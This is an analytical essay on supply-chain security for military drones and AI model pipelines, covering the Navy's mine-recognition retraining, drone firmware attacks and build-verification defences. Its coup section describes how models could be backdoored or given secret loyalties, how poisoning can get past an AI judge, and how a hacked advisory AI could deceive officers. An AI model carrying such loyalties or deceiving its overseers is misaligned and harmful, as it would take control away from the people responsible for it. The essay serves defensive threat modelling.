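The developers who retrain the models include the weapons maker Northrop Grumman, the sonar software company SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to ExecutiveBiz, a trade news site. They use tools from five other companies. Domino Data Lab provides the platform on which the developers train models and convert them for the vehicles. The platform runs in a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work, at a security level meant for sensitive but unclassified data, according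 to the company's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*. Latent AI adapts the models to the vehicles' hardware. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes the company's role as monitoring models in use and helping developers find the causes of errors. Arize AI and Weights & Biases supply other tools.

Counting Amazon, at least nine organisations outside the Navy therefore handle the models or the systems that produce them. An intruder inside a monitoring company might be able to hide a model's failures, while one who controlled Domino's platform would be much closer to the weights. The platform also lets developers bring in open-source tools, so a poisoned package like the LiteLLM releases could be another way in.

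The Navy has said the least about testing. Commodore Shaun Lieb, who commanded a task force that used the models, said his people had updated them quickly "while simultaneously remaining confident in their performance", but he did not say which tests gave them that confidence.

Crews used to take a vehicle out of the water to install a new AI model on it. They can now send the model remotely when the vehicle surfaces.

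### From six months to six days

The Navy tried the whole process at an exercise in the autumn of 2023. It collected sensor data, trained models on a wider range of threats and returned the models to the operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that update time fell by 97%, from six months to a few days. Domino puts the new time at six days, which is consistent with that percentage. Latent AI also cites 97%, but it gives an 18-fold reduction as well, which would be only about 94%. These figures all come from a demonstration, and a routine update in wartime may take longer.

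The war with Iran gave the US Navy a reason to update its mine-hunting vehicles quickly. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) is a Reuters report on the effort to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. In it, Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, gives the example of vehicles trained to find Russian mines in the Baltic, which he says his company's software could make ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. Robinson had a commercial interest in this claim, and the Navy had no immediate comment.

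Stone reports that the Navy's new contract with Domino is worth up to $99.7 million. According to the Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026), the Navy has committed to only $16.6 million, for the first 12 months, and the rest depends on four yearly options that would extend the work to April 2031.

Domino does the work in San Francisco. Under a similar contract the year before, it was to do 90% of the work at its own facilities and the rest at government sites, according to EnvZone's *Domino Data Labs Awarded $16.5M Sole-Source Contract for Software Licenses and Integration* (2025). An intruder might therefore reach a naval system through an ordinary company's offices. Domino Data Lab's *Domino Secures APFIT Award for Advanced AI* (2025) says the company was still seeking a facility clearance, which American contractors need for classified work, and expected to run its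 platform on classified military systems soon.

AMMO's models recognise objects and do not decide where a vehicle goes or what it attacks. Someone who captured the pipeline could make the vehicles overlook certain mines, one of which might then sink a ship, but could not use the model to give the vehicles orders. This limit may change as the Navy finds other uses for the pipeline. DIU officials told Bloomberg that the Navy was exploring whether the same technology could identify enemy ships and planes.

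Other Navy projects rely on frequent retraining. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) describes a "rapidly retrainable" sonar system for finding submarines, which the Navy tried out in a Pacific exercise in summer 2026. In October 2026 the software company Applied Intuition announced a contract to put a recognition system on five destroyers. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026), a post on an investment site, the system identifies nearby vessels from camera and infrared images and sends selected clips ashore for retraining. The Navy has not named the ships or given an installation date.

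### The attack on the "1001" firmware

In the summer of 2023 a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front released "1001", modified firmware for drones made by DJI, a Chinese company whose small quadcopters both sides fly in Ukraine. The firmware removes DJI's limits on height and distance, ignores its no-fly zones and stops the drone from broadcasting its identity. Shakirov writes in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that nobody can remove the firmware once it is installed.

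The group supplied service centres with specially prepared laptops, called terminals, which received new firmware versions from its servers. Drone owners had to bring their drones to a centre for installation. The group did not offer the firmware for download, apparently to keep it from civilians and Ukrainians. By August 2024 there were more than 400 centres, and by the end of May 2025 the network claimed to have converted 250,000 drones. Nobody can verify these totals, and the military analyst Sam Bendett questioned an earlier one. Shakirov finds them plausible because they work out at only one or two drones per centre per day.

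In early July 2025 attackers broke into the group's servers, put a false message on the terminals and shut the servers down. The developers told the centres to disconnect their terminals in case the attackers could still reach them. This stopped the conversion of new drones, which Shakirov estimates had been running at 500 to 560 a day. The total loss is unclear because it is uncertain how long the stoppage lasted. The Record later wrote that the breach had briefly disabled the systems.

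The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* quotes the developers as calling the risk of a backdoor "extremely low". They later said they had checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. They had an interest in reassuring the soldiers who flew the drones, and no outsider is known to have repeated the check. But there is no evidence that the attackers took control of any drone, and drones that already had the firmware could fly without the servers.

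The false message shows that the attackers could send something to the terminals, but not that they could have sent altered firmware. It is not publicly known whether the terminals or drones checked firmware signatures. If they did, the attackers would also have needed the signing key.

Nobody claimed responsibility, though Shakirov thinks a Ukrainian intelligence agency is a reasonable guess. Ukraine's military intelligence service had claimed a similar attack in February 2024 against another Russian project that modified software for drone equipment. Kyiv Post reported at the time that Russian forces had lost access to their drones, a claim that came from the Ukrainian side. Shakirov writes only that users could not update their drone controllers. He adds that the attackers had apparently flooded the servers with traffic, though it is unclear whether they also used other means.

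### A malicious file on a drone maker's update server

In late October 2026, intruders attacked the internal update server of Quantum Systems, a German drone maker that supplies Ukraine and Germany's armed forces. The company announced the attack on 12 November (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Виробник дронів Quantum Systems зазнав кібератаки на сервер оновлень ПЗ QBase*, 2026). According to Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026), the intruders had put malicious software on the server. They tried to use it to push a tampered file into QBase, the program that controls the drones' missions, according to Fadda's *L'aggiornamento che non doveva arrivare* (2026).

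Quantum Systems said that the attack had failed and that there was "no risk" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update*), but the Bundeswehr stopped using the company's drones as a precaution. *German Military Grounds Quantum Systems Drones Following Reported Cyberattack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted the company's operations.

The "1001" attackers are known only to have interrupted updates, whereas these intruders tried to deliver their own code through the update channel. If the company is right, the intruders did not change how any drone behaved. The German military still lost the use of its drones for a time. An enemy may therefore be able to ground a fleet just by making its owner doubt the latest update. A stolen key can similarly force its owner to choose between revoking it and accepting the risk of leaving it in use.

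The failure is more reassuring if the customers' machines rejected the file because it lacked a valid signature, since that protection worked as designed and should work again. If an employee happened to notice something odd, the next attempt might succeed.

### Police drones and the maker's power to change them

Much less is public about how police forces update their drones and robots. A force that buys a commercial drone usually relies on the manufacturer for the drone's software, and the manufacturer can itself change what the drone will do, with no intruder involved.

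DJI provided an example of this in the United States in January 2025. For years it had blocked its drones from flying into certain restricted areas. Hunterbrook's *CHINA'S DJI, WORLD'S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS* describes an update that let ordinary owners fly over airports, military bases and wildfires. Hunterbrook is affiliated with an investment fund that may have a financial interest in the companies Hunterbrook covers. But DJI publicly defended the change, saying it was returning control to the operators, who are legally responsible for their flights.

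The Russian volunteers had to modify DJI's firmware to remove its no-fly zones, while DJI could lift such restrictions with an ordinary update. Although the American change was not aimed at police, a police force with the same drones would depend on DJI to keep any built-in limits, such as a ban on flying over a parliament or a courthouse.

### Approval, keys and working without updates

The Navy appears to make the final decision about AMMO's models. Stone describes software the Navy uses to track how models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections. It is not publicly known which officer must approve a new model, what score it has to reach or whether anyone outside the project reviews it. The Russian volunteers seem to have written, approved and distributed their firmware themselves, so a soldier who brought in a drone had to trust them completely.

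It is also not publicly known who holds the signing keys for any of these systems, or whether an AMMO vehicle checks a signature before accepting a model. These details matter most where contractors do much of the work. If a contractor can sign a model and send it to the vehicles, an intruder who compromises that contractor may not need to enter a naval network. If the Navy keeps the key, the intruder must get a poisoned model through the Navy's tests. The Navy will then sign it without knowing it is poisoned, as SolarWinds did with the compromised Orion updates.

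Most of these machines can work without updates for a while. Underwater vehicles have to, because communication is poor while they are submerged. A vehicle running an old model will still find familiar mines but may miss new types, so delaying an update does more harm as the enemy changes its weapons. The Bundeswehr's decision shows that commanders may ground machines that could still fly if they no longer trust the software that controls them. An owner who has kept a thoroughly tested older version could go back to that instead.

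### Speed against checking

Armed forces want fast updates because their enemies adapt. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* (2025) reports that Russian developers had recently added machine learning to a reconnaissance drone and to the Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target. It also reports that Russia's airborne forces were adding optical navigation to another drone. A model trained to recognise last year's drones may not recognise these, and a navy clearing a strait during a war will not want to wait six months for a better model.

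Shortening the update cycle from six months to six days raises the number of updates from two a year to about 60. Each update gives an intruder another chance to insert a backdoor, and the shorter cycle leaves testers less time to find it. A two-week trial on an isolated vehicle fits easily into six months, but on a six-day cycle the Navy would have sent out two more models before the trial ended. Even that trial might have missed a backdoor like SUNBURST, which stayed dormant for up to two weeks.

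Fast updates also have a security benefit. If an intruder poisons one model and then loses access, the next model may replace it within days. This works best if the developers train the replacement from a clean starting point, because some of the planted behaviour may survive if they start from the poisoned weights. Which method AMMO's developers use is not public.

Loading software by hand limits how far a malicious version can spread. Suppose the attackers had altered the "1001" firmware and nobody had noticed. At 560 drones a day, the centres would have needed

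250,000 / 560 ≈ 446 days

to install it on as many drones as they claimed to have converted. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached about 109,000 computers a minute. The comparison is rough, because the 560 counts new conversions and the centres may also have updated older drones. Manual loading did nothing to prevent the stoppage, however, since all the terminals depended on the same servers.

Isolating a network has a similar limit. It blocks intruders who, like those in the SolarWinds compromise, need a live connection to send commands or copy data out. But staff still have to bring in new software and models, and a backdoor with a built-in trigger can come in with them. Domino's plan to move its platform onto classified systems would put commercial software, including any flaws it contains, inside an isolated network.

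A force may be able to update different parts of a system at different speeds. AMMO's developers can update the recognition model without replacing the vehicle's hardware. A similar separation could let a navy send out new mine-recognition models within days, with sailors reviewing the detections, while taking months to check any change to the software that decides whose orders a vehicle obeys. The fast update channel would then have to be unable to alter the software that requires the slower checks. On the Viasat modems, a management command was enough to run a destructive program, even though the company found no tampering with its normal update process.

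## Whether a captured pipeline could deliver command of automated forces

The intruders who attacked the "1001" servers and Quantum Systems are not known to have commanded any drones. Some researchers expect such attacks to achieve more as armies automate more of their work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about very rapid AI progress, lists backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders and cyber-warfare among the possible ways to take over an AI-controlled military. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this argument at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

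### The argument about AI-enabled coups

In a coup, a small group seizes the government illegally, usually with the help of soldiers. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Established democracies have rarely had them, it argues, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The part of its argument that concerns pipelines runs roughly as follows:

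1. Machines replace the soldiers and police officers whose refusal could stop a coup.
2. The behaviour of those machines comes from a few sources.
3. Someone can alter those sources without the owner's knowledge.
4. A small group could therefore turn an automated force against its government, or neutralise it.

Machines have not yet replaced these people. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an article from the US National Defense University, place military AI systems on a spectrum of autonomy, with tools that gather data and find patterns at the lower end. The Navy's mine-recognition models belong near that end, since sailors review what they find. Forethought itself wrote in 2025 that military systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for anyone to stage a coup by hacking them. AI models have improved greatly since then, but better models do not by themselves mean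 that militaries have deployed armed robots. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. This increase shows strong demand for military AI, but not how much of that value was for autonomous weapons.

A coup would not require a fully automated army, however. Forethought points out that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups can win only if the rest of the army stays out. According to Forethought, other units may hold back because they fear bloodshed, believe the coup is popular, or do not understand what is happening until it is too late. The machines that matter most are therefore the ones that would otherwise defend the government, and these could be a small part of the force.

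Drones of the same type may all run the same model, but the behaviour of a whole army's machines comes from more sources, because armies buy drones, vehicles and radios from many makers. Forethought replies that if one AI company gets far ahead of the rest, competing contractors may all use its models to design their weapons. Those models could reuse the same techniques and code, leaving the same flaws in different contractors' products. A disloyal model could also insert such flaws deliberately, which might be easier than hiding a loyalty in the weapons themselves. This is plausible, given how much code AI already writes, but nobody has publicly traced a flaw shared by several weapons to one model.

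The best-supported claim is that someone can secretly alter the source. The SolarWinds intruders did this with ordinary software, and researchers have done it with AI models in experiments. Lamerton and Roger found that inspecting training data can expose the tampering, but this is not certain to work. Banerjee and Aarne cite a poisoning method called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples got past an AI judge that had full details of the attack. No publicly known case of such tampering involves a model in a deployed weapon.

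A force captured through its pipeline might stand idle, spare or ignore certain targets, or obey a new commander, and these outcomes differ greatly in how hard they are to achieve.

### Machines that stand idle

An intruder who wants to disable machines needs to reach them only once, through an update or a management system like Viasat's. The intruder has to stay hidden only until the attack begins. The payload can trigger on a preset date, so the intruder needs no connection to the machines after delivering it, and the whole operation may take minutes.

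This outcome has plenty of precedent. The Viasat and NotPetya attacks disabled machines on a large scale, and a faulty CrowdStrike update did so by accident. The Bundeswehr grounded its Quantum Systems drones after an attack that, according to the maker, had failed.

### Machines that spare certain targets

To make a drone ignore vehicles with a certain marking, an intruder has to change its recognition model or the software that selects targets. The marking itself is the trigger, so the intruder doesn't need to communicate with the drone afterward. But the altered behaviour has to go unnoticed from before the drone's tests until the battle, much longer than a crude fault would have to. Banerjee and Aarne describe how attackers can make a backdoor activate only when two signals occur together, so testers who happen to produce one of them see nothing unusual.

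This kind of tampering may be the easiest to mistake for an accident, since recognition models already miss some objects. Experiments have produced image models with backdoors activated by visual triggers, though no weapon is publicly known to have had one. The software attacks selected targets in a similar way, CCleaner by network and ASUS by hardware address. A foreign army could use such a backdoor to protect its tanks, and domestic plotters could use one to drive past automated checkpoints.

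### Machines that obey a new commander

An intruder who wants to command automated forces must either change whose orders the machines accept or train a model to be loyal to the intruder, with enough judgement to act on that loyalty. If the machines need live orders, the intruder must keep a channel open while the owner tries to jam it or shut it off. The machines must also reject the owner's orders. Once they start to act, the intruder loses secrecy and must keep control for as long as the machines are useful.

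Three earlier software attacks are partial precedents for command of automated forces. SUNBURST's operators could run programs on their victims' computers, and the XZ backdoor would have let whoever held its private key run any command on an affected server. Both involved ordinary computers, which their owners could unplug. Stuxnet came closer, because it reprogrammed industrial controllers and hid the changes from the people running them. But its makers built it for one narrow task in a kind of plant they had studied, while a force holding a capital would meet crowds, roadblocks and counter-attacks that nobody had fully planned for.

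Training also seems to produce obedience less reliably than simple misbehaviour. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, a loyalty to one politician activated in about 70% of the test conversations that should have set it off. A fixed-trigger backdoor worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples. To see what the difference could mean, suppose again that a malicious update reaches 6,840 of 10,000 vehicles. A fault that works on all of them leaves the owner with 3,160 vehicles. A loyalty that works on 70% of them gives the intruder

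6,840 × 0.7 = 4,788

vehicles and leaves the owner with 5,212, which is more than half the fleet. The 70% comes from text models in conversations, so it is only an illustration. Copies of one model in the same situation might also all respond in the same way, which would make the result closer to all or nothing.

A loyalty that activates too early could be as damaging to the plot. If 10,000 vehicles carry it for 180 days, that makes 1.8 million vehicle-days, on any of which a single vehicle could give it away. To keep the chance of even one premature activation below 50%, the daily rate for each vehicle must be below

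ln 2 / 1,800,000 ≈ 1 in 2.6 million.

Lamerton and Roger's main models wrongly activated in up to one in 40 conversations that resembled the real condition. They designed these conversations to be confusing, so ordinary duties would presumably cause far fewer errors, but their experiment was much too small to show an error rate low enough for a fleet. An intruder could almost eliminate accidental activation by requiring a signed command, as the XZ backdoor did. But ordinary program code would have to check the signature, and an inspector is more likely to find such code than a learned loyalty.

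### The known intrusions compared

In the table, time undetected runs from the first known malicious version or release until someone outside the attack noticed it. Stuxnet's time starts in November 2007 because Symantec showed in 2013 that a version older than the 2009 one was in circulation by then. Some intruders, such as those at SolarWinds, had been inside for much longer than the table shows.

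| Intrusion | Time undetected | Reach | Aim | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Over two and a half years | Windows computers, probably one target plant | Sabotage | Antivirus company |
| CCleaner | Four weeks | 2.27 million users, 40 computers selected | Probably espionage | Security researchers |
| M.E.Doc (NotPetya) | Over ten weeks | Over 2,000 companies in Ukraine | Destruction | The attack itself |
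| ASUS | At least seven months | Over 57,000 users, about 600 addresses selected | Probably espionage | Antivirus company |
| SolarWinds | Nine months | Under 18,000 customers, about 100 exploited | Espionage | Alert about an employee's phone |
| Viasat | Not public | Tens of thousands of modems | Disruption | The attack itself |
| XZ Utils | Five weeks | Mostly test versions of Linux | Unknown | Slow logins |
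| "1001" firmware | Not public | Servers and terminals | Disruption | False message on terminals |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About an hour or less | Perhaps 2,500 organisations | Theft of credentials | Computer out of memory |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 26 minutes | About 49,000 downloads | Theft of credentials | Security researcher |
| Quantum Systems | Not public | One update server | Tampering with drone software | Not public |

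The table contains only intrusions that somebody found. It would omit a backdoor that stayed dormant until a routine update removed it, or one that is still dormant. A plotter would be most likely to plant these kinds, so the times in the table may be much shorter than a careful intruder could achieve. Kim and colleagues could estimate how many abused certificates they had missed, but nobody has a comparable estimate for captured pipelines. The table also omits attempts that companies stopped quietly, which makes it impossible to work out how often intruders succeed.

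Even with these gaps, the table gives a plotter some reason to worry. Slow logins, an unfamiliar phone and a computer that ran out of memory exposed three of the attacks, and none of the people who noticed was looking for a compromised supplier. A plot to command a fleet might have to stay undetected through months of such accidents, although far fewer people watch a closed military system than a public software package.

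None of these intruders is known to have tried to command an armed force, so the argument about coups has no direct precedent. But this is weak evidence about whether such an attack is possible, because spies had no use for command and in most of these cases there were no armed machines to take over.

### Restoring the old version

Owners who discover the tampering can withdraw the update and reload an older version. This is a strong defence if they discover it before the plotters act. Even a routine clean release can be enough, as it apparently was at M.E.Doc in May 2017.

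Repair is a much weaker safeguard once a plot is under way, because a seizure of power may need only hours. The plotters have to hold on until other units, officials and the public come to regard the outcome as settled. Recovery from the CrowdStrike outage took nearly 11 days, even with no enemy interfering. If plotters won on the first night, the government might no longer exist by the time its machines were repaired.

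To replace the compromised software, the owner needs a clean copy, a trusted signing key and a way to deliver the copy, and someone who has captured the pipeline may control all three. If the backdoor has long been dormant, older versions may also contain it. Technicians could still load a copy by hand from an isolated archive if they can reach the machines and the machines do not resist.

### Several suppliers

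A force with several kinds of machine is harder to capture as a whole. Suppose that an intruder has a 10% chance of capturing any one supplier's pipeline, and that the chances are independent. If the whole force comes from one supplier, there is a 10% chance of losing all of it. With three suppliers, the chance of losing everything falls to

0.1³ = 0.1%,

while the chance of losing at least one part rises to

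1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

Spreading purchases between suppliers therefore protects well against someone who needs the whole force, but it gives more openings to someone who needs only part of it. The coups in Dahomey and Ghana suggest that part may be enough if the remaining forces stay out of the fight. The chances of compromising each supplier would also not be independent if all three used the same AI model to write their code, or the same compromised package.

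### Fuel, repairs and orders

Plotters who controlled only the machines would still need people to recharge, arm and repair them, and each of these people could refuse. Small battery-powered drones need recharging after a short flight, so the plotters would soon depend on ground crews, though larger vehicles might last for days. Forethought expects that robots could eventually do this work too, which would remove the crews' power to refuse, but that would require much more automation than any army has now.

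An intruder also needs to know where to send the machines. Staff officers normally give a commander reports, maps and a plan, and an intruder who has captured only the update channel has none of these. Capable AI systems might do some of this staff work. Otherwise the intruder needs people who know the force well, and must trust them to keep quiet.

These problems matter less if the plotters only want the machines to stay out of the way. Forethought notes that someone who cannot take control of military AI systems might still be able to stop them from intervening. A few dozen armed supporters could then occupy government buildings while the automated units meant to oppose them stand idle. Past intrusions offer better precedent for this than for any other way a captured pipeline might help a coup.

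Disabling the machines is not sufficient alone, because someone must still arrest ministers and guard the television station. A sudden failure of the whole force would also be conspicuous. Soldiers who stay in their barracks may be loyal, undecided or waiting for orders, but thousands of machines failing together look like an attack. People might mistake the failure for the start of a foreign invasion and mobilise everyone still able to fight.

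### Officials and executives who need no break-in

People who lawfully run a pipeline already have the access that an outside intruder has to steal, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can present unusual access as a business need. Insiders may also be harder to prosecute than outsiders, who break the law by entering the system. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the main American computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

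They also mention the Volkswagen emissions fraud as an example of what powerful people may do when nobody holds them accountable. The fraud is also a useful precedent because a manufacturer secretly built triggered behaviour into its own fleet, without any outsider having to break in. Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them, so the cars passed but polluted more on the road. However, the purpose was to sell cars, and the software did not take control away from drivers.

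Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers on AI models, while Forethought thinks the greatest danger of secret loyalties comes from the leaders of AI companies. These views are compatible because the attackers would gain different things. A foreign state can benefit from enemy drones that fail or do not attack its tanks, without having to govern anyone. An executive or official has more use for machines that obey their commands, because they know the country's institutions and could stay to run them.

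A head of state might be able to take command of automated forces without hiding anything. Forethought describes a scenario in which a government hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The head of state could later give an illegal order openly, and the robots might obey it. Signatures, hashes and reproducible builds would not help, because they would only confirm that the robots ran the software the government had ordered. Only the people who wrote, approved or reviewed the design could have prevented it. That review can be limited. Forethought cites projects of the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that helped start Project AMMO, as an example of military purchasing with less oversight, though it does not suggest that anyone misused those projects.

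In 2026 American courts considered whether a lawful supplier could be a threat to the armed forces. Anthropic's contracts barred using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article based on an appeals court's opinion, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded in February that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk.

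The Pentagon claimed it could not rely on Anthropic because the company might "pull the plug" over its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). At another hearing, reported by S&P Global, a government lawyer argued that Anthropic might manipulate future updates to interfere with military operations. The company's lawyer replied that Anthropic could not change Claude, or cut off access to it, once it was running on government systems, and the government's lawyer did not dispute this. Both arguments can be sound, because a developer with no access to an installed model may still determine what the next version does, and the customer must then decide whether to install it.

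The courts reached different conclusions under separate laws. In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation before her unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she thought the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic was inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". In September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion, finding "ample support" for the claim of a national-security risk. There is no public evidence that Anthropic ever altered a model to harm the military.

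The dispute shows how hard it is to decide who should have final control over how automated forces are used. A supplier that can forbid certain uses might stop officials from turning the machines on the public, much as soldiers can by refusing an order, but it could also paralyse a force that was acting lawfully. If the government takes that power away, one fewer party can refuse. The Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products allowed up to 180 days. Although this was a planned replacement rather than an emergency, it suggests that an army may be unable to quickly replace a model it depends on.

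### Recruiting officers and altering machines

Plotters who rely on people take a risk with everyone they approach. If each person has an independent probability *q* of warning the authorities, the chance that nobody does so among *n* people is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q*, the chance that each person who knows of a plot exposes it, is 2%, a plot known to five people has about a 90% chance of staying secret, but one known to 60 has only about a 30% chance. Real plotters improve these odds by approaching friends first and telling most soldiers nothing until they march. The plot still depends on the soldiers obeying, and some may refuse when they learn what the orders are for.

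A plot that works through a pipeline may require fewer people to know about it. One person with a credential like LiteLLM's owner token might be enough if a single account can override the rest. If separate teams label the data, train the model, test it and sign it, the plotter can try to deceive them instead of recruiting them, as the SolarWinds intruders deceived the company's staff. But the intrusion may take many people. Microsoft estimated that 1,000 engineers worked on the SolarWinds attack, and even if that was far too high, each participant knew something they could have revealed. AI agents could reduce the number of people needed.

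Plotters who have a copy of the model can also privately test its response to thousands of versions of the order, whereas asking one general a hypothetical question may end the plot. Forethought thinks this testing could matter a great deal, because militaries will probably deploy systems that have had no training about coups. Nobody would then know in advance how those systems would react. Plotters would take a much smaller risk if they could find out which systems would help them, but the owner could run the same tests if it thought to.

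Refusal could also be more uniform in an automated force. Soldiers differ, so some may join a coup while others resist, and a commander who loses one unit may keep the next. Copies of one model share their weights, so if one copy refuses an order, the others may too. A plotter who misjudged the model could lose the whole force at once, but if the model complied, there would be no waverers to win over. Forethought adds that a plotter could search for legal arguments that persuade the machines, perhaps using a loophole that human officers would not take seriously.

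A machine will not expose the plot to a journalist, as a human conspirator might, unless its training gives it a tendency to do so. But every vehicle that installs the altered model holds a copy of the evidence. A technician might notice odd behaviour, an enemy might capture a vehicle and study it, and investigators could examine the file years later. A human conspirator who says nothing and writes nothing down leaves much less evidence. How much this helps the owner depends on whether anyone can recognise a planted loyalty in the weights, which is still very difficult for large models.

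Where people still command the force, attackers could use a captured pipeline to mislead them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers take advice from the same AI system, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has wide support in the military and has already succeeded. There is no known case of this. It would not require armed robots, but officers would have to trust the system more than what they could learn by telephoning one another.

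## Defences for builds, updates and training runs

Most victims of the intrusions described so far could check an update only by the maker's signature, and the intruders had defeated that check before the update arrived. Stronger defences let somebody other than the maker check the product, or require several people to agree before a machine accepts it. These defences work fairly well for ordinary programs, but for AI models the most powerful check, repeating the work and comparing the results, is either unavailable or expensive.

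### Rebuilding a program independently

If Orion's build had been reproducible, an outsider could have exposed SUNSPOT by repeating the build on a clean machine. That machine would have compiled the original source file and produced a different program from the one SolarWinds shipped. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists Debian, Tails and NixOS among the Linux projects that have put substantial work into making their builds reproducible.

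Debian now requires reproducible builds. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* reports that since 9 May 2026 the project has kept packages that cannot be reproduced out of its testing branch, from which the next stable version comes. Packages already in the branch may not become less reproducible. In a follow-up to the announcement, Gevers (2026, *bits from the release team*) added that maintainers can apply for exceptions.

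Making a build reproducible can take a lot of tedious work, since a time stamp or a change in the order of files is enough to alter the result. Rebuilding also does not protect against malicious source code. Anyone who rebuilt Debian's XZ package from the poisoned release archive would have got the same backdoor. Most buyers of closed software cannot rebuild it, although an army could require access to the source and the right to build it as a condition of the contract.

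Independent rebuilds also agree with one another if they all use the same malicious compiler, as in Thompson's attack. Diverse double-compiling, a test that the computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed in the 2000s, addresses this. Let *S* be the compiler's source code, *M* the installed compiler that somebody suspects, and *T* an unrelated compiler for the same language. The tester first compiles *S* with *T*, and then compiles *S* again with the result:

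*X* = *T*(*S*),

*Y* = *X*(*S*).

*X* and an honest *M* contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But both are working versions of the compiler that *S* describes, so they must translate the same input the same way, and *Y* should match *M*(*S*) bit for bit. If *M* carries Thompson's backdoor, *M*(*S*) will contain it but *Y* will not.

*T* can contain backdoors, as long as none of them is triggered by compiling *S*. The test needs a reproducible build and a second compiler that can handle *S*, and a newer language may not have one. Few projects run the test routinely. It also cannot find a backdoor that is visible in *S* itself.

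### Attestations and public logs

Many users will never rebuild the software they use, so they need evidence of how it was built, such as a provenance attestation that names the build service, the source repository and the build instructions. Many attestations use in-toto, an open format for signed statements about each step of a process. SLSA grades the service that issues them. At Build Level 2, a hosted service signs the attestation, so an attacker who registers a lookalike package cannot produce one that names the genuine repository as its source. Build Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and from the signing key.

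An attack on TanStack, a collection of libraries for building websites, showed why this isolation matters. The attack led OpenAI to replace its Mac certificate a second time. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attacker made a renamed copy of a TanStack repository and used it to propose a harmless-looking change. A badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code with the project's privileges, and the code planted files in a cache, a store that later builds reuse. When TanStack's maintainers next ran their release process, it loaded those files, which took a temporary publishing token from the build machine's memory. On 11 May 2026 the attacker used the token to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes.

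All of them had valid attestations that named the right repository, workflow and branch, and several reports described these attestations as Level 3. SLSA (2026) replies that npm, the site that distributes the packages, reaches only Level 2 with its built-in attestations, and that a Level 3 service would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the written requirements do forbid one build from putting false entries into a cache that another build uses.

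SLSA also acknowledges that an attestation helps little once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, because it then accurately describes a compromised build. Even a user who accepted only packages from TanStack's usual workflow would have accepted the malicious ones. Both runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, so a simple alarm for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. Instead, outsiders noticed it after about 20 minutes, and TanStack learned of it from them.

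Level 3 still requires developers to trust somebody. On GitHub, they currently reach it by using a shared workflow that they did not write, so they must trust whoever controls it. SLSA 1.2, the latest version of the standard, adds a separate track for source code, which records whether a change went through the required review and which accounts were involved. This record might have exposed the October attack on LiteLLM, in which the source came from an impostor's repository.

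No attestation can prove that the person who published a package intended to publish it. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) makes this point about Axios, the library whose compromise exposed OpenAI's signing certificate. The attackers posed as a company, invited the maintainer to a fake workspace and persuaded him to install malware. They then published through his logged-in browser, so an attestation would have correctly identified him as the publisher. The newsletter's author, who turned down a similar invitation from the same attackers, wants a second maintainer to approve each release of the most popular packages, but many of those packages have only one maintainer.

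The same author recommends a waiting period before machines install a new release. This requires few resources and would have protected OpenAI, but it delays fixes as well as attacks. If intruders are already exploiting a flaw, a week's wait gives them another week to use it. A company can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but an attacker may then label a malicious release as an urgent fix.

A public signing log lets a key's owner find signatures they did not know about. The log's operator can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. The operator hashes the entries, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash represents the whole list. To prove that one entry is among *n*, the operator supplies only about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries. A vehicle can refuse any update without such a proof.

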